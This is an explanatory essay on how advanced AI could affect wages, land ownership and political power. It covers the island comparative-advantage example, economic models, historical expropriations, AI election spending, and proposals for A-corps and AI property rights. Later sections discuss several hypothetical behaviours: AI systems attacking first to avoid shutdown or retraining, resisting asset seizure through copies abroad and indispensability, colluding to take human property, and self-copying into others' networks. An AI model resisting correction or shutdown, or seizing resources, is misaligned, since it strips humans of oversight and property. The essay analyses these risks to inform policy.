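This works partly because the newcomer can do only one job at a time. An AI system with enough copies of itself would both bake and mend nets. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and their relative price depends on how much of one it gives up to make the other. If machine time is the only thing in short supply, the islander benefits. A net then sells for the full 10 loaves that a machine could have baked in the time it takes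 to mend one, and he can earn 20 loaves a day.

### When the machines need the same land

The trouble starts when the copies run short of something people also need. Suppose a person has to eat 2 loaves a day, and growing the wheat for them takes an acre. The copies are machines that work as fast as the newcomer, and each needs only the solar power from a tenth of an acre.

An acre of solar panels can run ten machines, which mend 40 nets a day. Once all the land is in use, nobody will grow wheat on an acre unless the 2 loaves it yields sell for about as much as mending 40 nets earns. The islander used to be able to buy a loaf by mending a fifth of a net, and now he has to mend 20. His work is no worse than before, but he still mends only 2 nets a day, which earns him a twentieth of what he needs to stay alive.

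He also still has a comparative advantage in mending, because a day of his mending saves half a day of machine time, while a day of his baking would save only a tenth of a day. If he charges slightly less than the price of machine mending, his customer saves a little and he gets about a tenth of a loaf. Both gain from the trade, but he can't live on that amount of bread.

Leaving out the small cost of baking, he can live on his wage only if:

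his output / a machine's output ≥ land that feeds him / land that runs a machine

He produces half as much as a machine, so he can match its output per acre only if it uses at least twice as much land as he does. In the example, it uses a tenth as much. The same rule applies to energy or any other input that both people and machines need.

His wage could even fall to zero. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* lists factors the usual argument leaves out, including the costs of dealing with people and their less efficient use of valuable inputs. If the islander's workshop takes up more than a twentieth of an acre, a machine could use that land to mend more nets than he does, so nobody would hire him even if he worked for nothing. Nobody would hire him either if a machine had to spend more than half a day explaining the job and checking his nets.

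### Horses and tractors

Something like this happened to horses. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Canals and railways hadn't displaced horses, because people still needed them for other work. Tractors and motor vehicles gradually took over nearly all of that work. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

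Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives several reasons why people should do better than horses did. He argues that engines were better than horses by about the same margin at every job, whereas AI will be much better than people at some jobs and only slightly better at others, so people can specialise. They can also use new technology, as farmers did when they learned to drive tractors. And people own the AI systems, so they can spend the income on things that other people make.

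The first reason is weaker than it looks. The newcomer was ten times as good as the islander at one job and only twice as good at the other, but the islander still couldn't earn enough to eat. One reader of Tabarrok's post argued that because a person needs about 100 watts to stay alive, an AI system that did every job better on 10 watts would always be cheaper to employ, however uneven its advantages were. Another reader estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker might take 20 minutes.

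Learning to use new tools helps people only as long as they can use them better or more cheaply than machines can. If an AI system can also drive the tractor, the farmer is no better off than before he learned to drive it.

Ownership is the best reason to doubt the comparison with horses. Horses owned no pasture, couldn't vote and bought nothing from each other, and their owners decided how many to breed. People who own land can live on it or rent it out, and people with votes can tax whoever owns the machines. But this protects only those who have property or political power, and we can infer little from it about what anyone's work would be worth.

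### What economic models predict about wages

Economists have built several models of what would happen to wages if AI could do all the work. Their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different things would remain scarce.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine would need for each. Machines take over the tasks in that order, starting with those that need the least. Output depends on every task, and people still have to do the ones machines can't, so wages can rise for a long time as automation spreads. But wages can fall before machines can do every task if automation moves faster than people can build machines and other equipment.

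| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Steadily, but some tasks always remain | They keep rising, much as they have over the past century |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse sooner |
| Early burst | Many tasks soon, and the rest slowly | They collapse, then recover and grow with output |

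Output grows about ten times as fast in the two AGI scenarios as in the first scenario, but wages collapse. Korinek and Suh find that a shortage of minerals or other fixed resources leaves workers worse off. Wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge.

Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. In his model, AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. A worker then earns what it would cost to do the same work by computer. If a machine that can replace one worker costs $1 million and its owner expects a return of 10 per cent a year, the worker can earn up to $100,000 a year, ignoring wear and running costs, but only $1,000 if the machine costs $10,000.

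Computing power is still scarce compared with the capacity of human brains. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers about 10^21. At those rates, the computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. If their total grew a billionfold, to 10^30, the work of all 8 billion people would be worth at most 0.8 per cent of output. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income would fall towards zero, with nearly all income going to the owners of computers.

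But he also finds that people's total wages would be no lower than before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would work outside it only if they earned at least as much there. This is a precise version of the claim that people could trade among themselves.

The proof assumes that nothing is scarce except computing power and human skill. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production also needs other limited resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI could help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. He also argues that wages and income from land, combined, would still rise. But that total could rise even if wages fell, so people who own no land could still end up poorer.

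In a published *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers "much less assured". They cite scarce materials, space and energy, and point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas people today would be moving from partial to full automation. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change who gets paid.

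### Would wages fall below what people need to live?

Phil Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, shows that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending on details that people with strong opinions often overlook. He criticises Korinek and Suh's calculation that wages would be low in a fully automated economy. Their result depends on which features of today's economy they hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for workers, and Trammell says there was no particular reason for their choice.

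Wages can fall because the supply of land is fixed. In a standard production function where a tenth of all income goes to land and other fixed resources, wages would fall by half if AI multiplied both the number of workers and the amount of equipment by 1,000, since 1,000^(−0.1) is about 0.50. If technology also became twice as productive, wages would return to their original level. Trammell thinks this effect is weak at present because natural resources receive a small share of income. It is far stronger on the island, where nothing can replace the land needed to make a loaf.

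Wages can also fall because people lose their tools. In another of Trammell's examples, owners can put equipment in workshops with people or in factories that run without them. As the factories become more productive, owners move equipment out of the workshops. If a third of the workshops' income goes to the owners of the equipment, making the factories four times as productive cuts wages in half, unless the technology that people use improves too. This example doesn't involve land, so a separate human economy would do better here, as long as its members owned their tools and kept them.

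In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025), Matthew Barnett argues that land and energy will matter more in the long run. For a while, new technology may raise wages faster than the growing number of AI workers lowers them. But even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. Once progress slows, adding more AI workers will lower wages. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence level by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

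These are guesses, not results of the model, and they concern only wages. Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could also receive income from investments, government welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the same case more confidently and expect most people to be much better off as wages collapse. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

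### What a separate economy would need

People with nothing to sell to the machines' owners have no money to spend on the machines' goods. The hopeful argument is that this would give them a reason to trade with each other. For example, a baker who can't afford a net mended by a machine would trade bread for one mended by a person.

People shut out of the main economy can trade among themselves, but they still need farms, energy, buildings and tools. A baker needs flour to make bread, and a barber and a singer with no land can exchange haircuts for songs but won't get any food that way. Many producers in the Soviet second economy, for example, relied on materials from state factories.

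They also need enough other people. Restrepo's zone without AI contains a small but representative part of the workforce, and his model assumes it can produce as much per person as the old economy did. A thousand people couldn't make their own tractors, antibiotics and computers, however much land they had, but a group the size of a large country probably could, given the right minerals. Trammell notes that opening trade between similar countries doesn't raise output much, which suggests that a country-sized group would lose little by keeping to itself.

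The group would have to stop its members from renting their land to outsiders. A farmer on the island gets 2 loaves a day from an acre of wheat, but the machines' owner would pay him 40 nets to rent the same land. If he accepts and spends them on imported bread, he is no worse off. If he spends them on a boat instead, the group has 2 fewer loaves a day to share.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

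People might not notice at first that they were being shut out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of the economy without any AI system planning it. The economy now serves people fairly well because they do most of the work and most of the buying. American consumers' spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60 per cent. If AI did the work, firms would have less reason to care what people wanted.

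Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. People may receive dividends or a basic income and live better than anyone does now, but most new mines, power stations and factories serve the purposes of AI systems. This is close to Restrepo's result, in which total wages hold up while labour's share of income falls towards zero.

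In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, as on the island. Firms may also stop making things that only people need, because other customers pay more. For example, an insulin plant needs enough paying patients to cover its fixed costs. If too few can pay, it will close, and the patients who still can won't be able to buy insulin at the old price. Some things, such as entertainment, might remain cheap because they mostly need computing power.

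The path from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least certain part of the argument. If people's incomes rose with the price of land, they could keep buying food even with a tiny share of total income. They would become poor only if the prices of things they needed rose faster than their incomes, or if someone took their property. *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* makes the second condition explicit, arguing that people will grow much richer "so long as property rights are respected".

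It is also unclear why an economy would produce mainly for machines. In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) imagined a mining company that buys steel to make robots and a steel company that buys the robots to mine more ore. The two could trade forever without serving anybody, but he thought such loops would form only by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and people own the shares. A rich person could pay to start a loop but would have little reason to.

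An AI system that owned itself could have a reason, if it wanted more robots or more computing power. Alexander allowed for this, but expected such owners to influence the economy only in proportion to their money. He imagined them holding 0.1 per cent of it, which would give them little influence. But an agent that grew to own half of all wealth could direct a great deal of production through its purchases.

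### Who owns the land

Whether people could support themselves therefore depends mostly on what they own and whether they can keep it. The table shows what different islanders receive each day if they rent all their land to the machines' owner and mend nets. A day's food costs 40 nets.

| Land owned | Rent, in nets | Wage, in nets | Share of food costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5% |
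| Half an acre | 20 | 2 | 55% |
| One acre | 40 | 2 | 105% |
| Two acres | 80 | 2 | 205% |

Machines that make a landless man's wage nearly worthless also raise the rent on his neighbour's field. If machines became ten times as good at mending nets, an acre would rent for 400 nets and a day's food would also cost about 400 nets. Someone who owned one acre could still eat, but a landless man's wages would cover only half a per cent of the cost of his food.

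An owner of one acre also does slightly better by trading with the machines than by joining a separate economy. She can buy 2 loaves with her rent and keep nearly 2 nets from her own work, whereas she would have 2 loaves and 1 net if she did everything herself. The separate economy is still useful to her as a fallback if the machines' owner stops trading. A man with no land gets too little from the machines and can bring only his work to the separate economy.

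He might still find an employer. Someone with two acres could feed herself from one and use the other to feed a singer, if she valued his songs more than the work of ten machines. Some people would, and others might feed him out of kindness, but he can't insist on either.

People can also lose their land legally. The island's tenants are safe until their ninety-nine-year leases run out, and then the landlord can ask for 40 nets an acre. A family that borrows against its field may lose it after one bad year. Even a tax of 10 per cent on the rental value of land would take 4 nets a day from the owner of one acre, leaving her with 38 when she needs 40 to eat.

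## Can wealth be turned into political control, and can a state take it back?

An islander with one acre can feed herself only as long as the magistrate treats the acre as hers, and the machines' owner depends on the magistrate too. Owning something means having a claim that courts will recognise and police will enforce, so even a very rich agent needs a government to uphold its property rights, which governments sometimes refuse to do.

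### Three governments that overrode ownership

On 5 April 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people in the United States to hand in their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates by 1 May. They could keep $100 worth, along with jewellery and rare coins. Anyone who refused risked a $10,000 fine or ten years in prison. The government paid $20.67 an ounce, and in January 1934 it raised the official price to $35, which gave the Treasury a paper profit of about $2.8 billion. Some people hid their coins. Americans couldn't freely own gold again until the end of 1974.

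Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia in 2003, with about $15 billion, mostly in the oil company Yukos, and he gave money to opposition parties. Police arrested him that October, and the tax authorities then demanded about $27 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned the company's main oil fields for about $9.4 billion to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's main shareholders $50 billion in 2014. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025 but has refused to pay.

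Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half of the total. Most of the money was in Europe, chiefly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks. Russia still legally owns these assets but can't use them. It could still use its gold, which was in Russia.

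In each case, banks, courts or registrars obeyed the government, so it could reach the property, and the owners' money did not protect them. A few officials froze the reserves, which were worth about a third of Elon Musk's fortune, over a weekend. A government could do the same to an AI system's bank accounts, shares and land, and could cut off the electricity to its data centres. It could act as quickly as the silver exchanges did when they changed their rules against the Hunts.

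An AI system would have some defences that Khodorkovsky lacked. It could keep copies of itself in several countries, so that if one government seized a data centre, the others would keep running. A rival government might protect it in return for its services. Its best defence would be to make itself necessary. If hospitals, tax offices and the army all ran on one company's AI, a government that froze the company's assets might be unable to pay its soldiers the next week.

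### A company that became a government

The English East India Company became the government of Bengal, and historians can trace fairly well what trade, soldiers and taxes each contributed to that.

For more than a century the Company was one of several foreign buyers in Bengal, the richest province of the Mughal Empire. It bought cotton and silk cloth and paid mostly in silver. In 1717 the emperor exempted it from customs duties in return for 3,000 rupees a year. Trade gave the Company an income, a fort at Calcutta, and allies among the bankers who handled its silver, but no say in who ruled. In June 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the new nawab (ruler) of Bengal, attacked Calcutta and took it within days.

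The Company retook Calcutta with soldiers from Madras and ships of the Royal Navy. In June 1757, at Plassey, Robert Clive led about 3,000 men against an army of perhaps 50,000. He won largely because Bengal's leading bankers and one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to betray the nawab. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne, and he paid Clive £234,000. Three years later it replaced him with Mir Qasim. Company employees were using the duty exemption for their private trade, so Mir Qasim abolished the duties for everyone, which let Bengali merchants compete. The Company went to war with him, and in October 1764 it defeated him and his allies at Buxar.

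In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. The Company now used these taxes to buy Bengal's cloth, so it needed far less silver from Europe. Its agents could force weavers to sell to the Company at prices the agents set. The taxes also paid for an army that had more than 150,000 men by the early nineteenth century.

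Trade alone had left the Company at the mercy of the nawab. The army let it choose the nawab, and the taxes let it keep the army without earning the money in a market. A rich AI company with no armed force would be in roughly the Company's position in 1756. But Bengal also shows how a foreign business can find partners inside a state, since the victory at Plassey owed much to the bankers and Mir Jafar. The Company was also lucky that the Mughal Empire was breaking up and no emperor could send an army to help the nawab.

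The British state took control from the Company slowly. The Company kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which may have killed millions of people. By 1772 it was close to bankruptcy, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate it. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. The Crown took over the Company's territories in 1858, after a large rebellion and 93 years after the Company had won its tax rights, so Bengal remained under foreign rule.

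### What money buys in elections

In a democracy, a rich agent could try to influence the government by spending money on politics instead of using an army. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reports that candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending about $1.8 trillion a year. Defence firms gave politicians more than $10 million when defence contracts were worth about $134 billion a year. If donations reliably bought contracts, we would expect the firms to have given far more.

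Ansolabehere and his co-authors also reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations affect votes in Congress, and most found no clear effect. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as people enjoy giving to charity.

Later studies found that money buys more than this suggests, including access to officials, though not necessarily votes. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group described the attendees as local constituents, 2.4 per cent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5 per cent when it described them as donors.

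Lobbying can also pay extremely well. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, 2009) examined a tax break that Congress passed in 2004 for companies bringing foreign profits home. Companies that had lobbied for it saved about $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. Congress might have passed the law without their help, so the true return was probably lower.

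The American elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily, mostly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of the two largest networks, Leading the Future, favours light federal regulation. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, favours stricter rules, and its backers include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei.

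NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its better record doesn't show that its money was more effective. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

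When the AI groups spent on close races, the results were mixed. Their most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

In South Carolina, a super PAC close to Leading the Future backed the Republican senator Darline Graham. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the race as the AI groups' largest bet of the general election. The groups spent $4.1 million on it according to NDTV Profit, and $4.8 million according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Graham lost in a state that President Trump had won by 18 points.

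Spending more was no more effective. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, about half of it in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the combined spending of the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs at $250 million and finds that most of the money spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Voters were turning against the AI industry despite this spending. In an exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

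These results suggest that money can't easily win an election for an unpopular cause. But $445 million was only about 0.05 per cent of Musk's fortune. One per cent would have been about $9 billion, roughly what all candidates, parties and groups together spent on the 2022 midterm elections. Nobody has yet tried to influence an election on that scale. Bores's defeat may also make other state politicians more reluctant to write AI laws, an effect that wouldn't show up in a count of wins and losses.

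### Power that doesn't depend on voters

A company might gain political control without winning elections if the government needed its products. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments that fear falling behind their rivals give AI companies special legal treatment, which helps the companies buy up firms in energy, transport and other industries. In this scenario, security agencies then bring the companies into partnership with the state, and the companies can punish a foreign country or a disfavoured business by cutting off its access to AI.

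Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. The scenario depends on the leading companies being hard to catch, but their leads have been short so far. A government in such a partnership might also end up controlling the company. During the Second World War, Ford stopped making cars and built bombers because American officials told it to.

Carvalho's second concern is that machines could end rulers' dependence on ordinary people, whether or not any company has a lead. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to grow food, pay taxes and fight. This has given ordinary people some power over them, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to shoot. If machines did all this work, an elite could stop paying for schools or pensions without becoming poorer or weaker. People could still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring the result.

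Money would also become more useful. At present it is hard to turn money into results, because the most talented people are scarce, hard to identify and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, when he was already worth billions. Musk founded SpaceX two years later with much less money, and SpaceX has been far more successful. If AI could do the work of the best engineers, anyone who could afford the computing power could run as many AI engineers as they liked. A talented newcomer with no money would then have little chance of competing with people who were already rich.

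This is the strongest reason to think that wealth could bring more political power in future than it did in 2026. It applies to rich people, companies and AI systems, though an AI system would first need some way to own the wealth.

### How could an AI system own anything?

No AI system can own property in its own name. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties, and that its owner may copy, alter or delete it.

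An AI system can still control money in practice. In 2024 Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. The chatbot's holdings were soon worth more than $1 million because of a cryptocurrency it had promoted, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after them. A system that knew the password to a cryptocurrency wallet could spend the money itself. But no court would help the system if someone stole the money or broke a promise to it.

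An AI system has to work through a person or a company to do anything that needs a signature, and companies need people too. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that the directors of a Delaware corporation must be human, although nothing stops a director from doing whatever an AI system suggests. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that ordinary company law would let a person set up a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. A court might well refuse to uphold such an arrangement.

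Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. They want it mainly because it is hard to know which AI system to hold responsible when something goes wrong. For example, an assistant might make seventeen copies of itself to improve your internet connection. If one copy breaks into a neighbour's network, it may no longer exist by the time the police arrive.

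An A-corp would act through a secret digital key. The AI system in charge would hold the main key and give others limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Banks and customers would check these permissions before dealing with any AI system, and a public register would list each A-corp's human owners. The law would treat anything an AI system did with the key as the A-corp's act, so a victim could sue the A-corp. The owners could lose what they had invested, and more if they had been at fault.

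The proposal also gives AI systems something to lose, because the A-corp would own the computing power they need to do anything. Arbel and colleagues expect the systems in charge to guard the key and to avoid lawsuits that would use up the A-corp's money. A-corps that shared their keys with unreliable systems would lose their assets and disappear.

The obvious objection to A-corps is that a successful one would grow rich. Arbel and colleagues answer that the income from AI would otherwise probably go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, keep A-corps out of critical industries, or limit their size until they had earned trust. These measures are sensible, but they all require a government that A-corps can't buy, threaten or make dependent on them. An A-corp's human owners could in principle take out all its money and close it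 down, but, like shareholders, they would probably know too little about it to be much of a safeguard.

### The case for giving AI systems rights

Salib and Goldstein go further and argue that AI systems themselves should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because this would make humans safer. They consider AI systems that are about as capable as people and have goals somewhat different from ours. Such a system expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it, so it has a reason to attack first. People who understand this have a reason to shut it down sooner.

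To illustrate the problem with made-up numbers, suppose people and AI systems would each have 50 units of resources if both kept the peace. If only one side attacks, it gets 90 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, they destroy 20 units and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80.

| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 50 each | People 0, AI systems 90 |
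| **People attack** | People 90, AI systems 0 | 40 each on average |

Each side does better by attacking. It can expect 90 instead of 50 if the other side holds back, and 40 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both sides attack and expect 40, although both could have had 50 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. New punishments for AI systems wouldn't help much, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose.

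Contracts can change these numbers. People might provide computing power in exchange for a new medicine, and both sides would gain. Let g be the total value to each side of all the trade that peace would allow, so that peace is worth 50 + g to each. If q is the chance that the other side will be peaceful, keeping the peace is better when:

q × (50 + g) > q × 90 + (1 − q) × 40, or q > 40/g

If trade is worth 50 units to each side, peace is the better choice only for a side that is more than 80 per cent sure the other is peaceful. At 150 units that threshold falls to 27 per cent, and below 40 units peace is never the better choice. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, and think that granting the rights would also show that people intended to keep the peace.

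They take seriously the danger that a rich AI system could buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. But they argue that wealth would make an attack worthwhile only if the system could win without spending much, with almost no risk, and without destroying much of what it wanted. They would also deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private, and systems that used their wealth to become more dangerous could lose their property rights.

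But peace could continue on terms that get worse and worse for people. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of everything and the AI systems had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 72 per cent from fighting and people could expect 8 per cent. Both sides would still prefer a deal, but people could get at most 28 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if each side were equally likely to win.

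The argument also needs people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein concede that these rights would do little good once people had no comparative advantage left. On the island, the problem arises while people still have one. The machines' owner pays a farmer 40 nets a day to rent her acre, and hardly gains from hiring her to mend 2 more. By taking the acre, the owner would save the whole rent and lose almost nothing if she stopped mending nets.

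### Would AI systems respect human property?

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems with property of their own would have a reason not to take people's property, even if people's work were worth nothing. Property in Alaska, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. People would stop investing, as they did when the Bolsheviks abolished private trade after 1918. Similarly, if AI systems took everything people owned, each system would have to worry that its own property could be taken next.

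Assadi adds that property rights for AI systems would give companies a commercial reason to train systems that share human aims, because a system entitled to wages would repay its training costs only if it chose to.

The three expropriations at the start of this section count against the idea that taking one group's property destroys everyone's confidence. After Roosevelt took Americans' gold, they went on buying houses and shares. Russia's economy grew by more than 6 per cent a year from 2004 to 2007, helped by rising oil prices, while the state dismantled Yukos. Owners can stay confident if they can see why the victim was singled out and are sure they are different. AI systems might see humans as clearly different from themselves, and so not fear for their own property if humans lost theirs.

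Assadi replies that the world could divide in many ways other than people against AI systems. AI systems will probably differ a lot in ability and aims, and some will work closely with people. A conflict might be between two mixed groups of people and AI systems, or between workers and owners. Assadi also notes that Amazon doesn't rob ice cream sellers, although it is far better organised than they are. Enslaving AI systems would be the surest way to unite them against people.

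Assadi's argument fails if one AI system becomes so powerful that it doesn't need anyone else's trust. Assadi gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a sudden self-improving leap, which could produce such a system. The argument also fails if AI systems can cooperate so well that they don't need property rights among themselves. Assadi expects such cooperation to remain difficult even for very intelligent systems, because they would still have secrets and couldn't always commit to keeping a promise.

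Agreeing to take human property would be easier for AI systems with the same aims. If a few developers each managed to give all their systems the same aims, millions of copies might act like two or three agents, which could negotiate with each other. Fear of setting a precedent restrains owners who don't know what position they will be in later, but a group of AI systems that could predict its own future well might conclude that it could safely take human property once. As long as people owned most things and AI systems did most of the work, the systems would be giving up a large income every year, so they would have a lasting reason to seek such an agreement.

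People could also lose their position without anyone taking it from them. In eighteenth-century Britain, landowners held most of the wealth and dominated Parliament. The law went on protecting their estates during the Industrial Revolution, but the new fortunes came from factories and railways. Landowners were free to invest in these, and some did very well. Many of their descendants are still rich, but landowners as a class came to own a much smaller share of the economy.

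Faster growth would speed this up. Suppose people own everything at first, but a tenth of the return on their property goes each year to AI systems that manage it or have better ideas for using it. If total wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, people's wealth grows by 2.7 per cent, and their share halves in about 240 years. At 30 per cent growth, people's wealth grows by 27 per cent a year and their share halves in about 30 years, by which time they would be more than a thousand times as rich as at the start.

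Most people would accept that bargain if it lasted. Whether it lasted would depend on who enforced the law by then. If many independent AI systems with property of their own served as judges and police, they might protect human owners for the reasons Assadi gives. If copies of a single system filled those roles, people would keep their land only as long as that system, or whoever controlled it, allowed them to.
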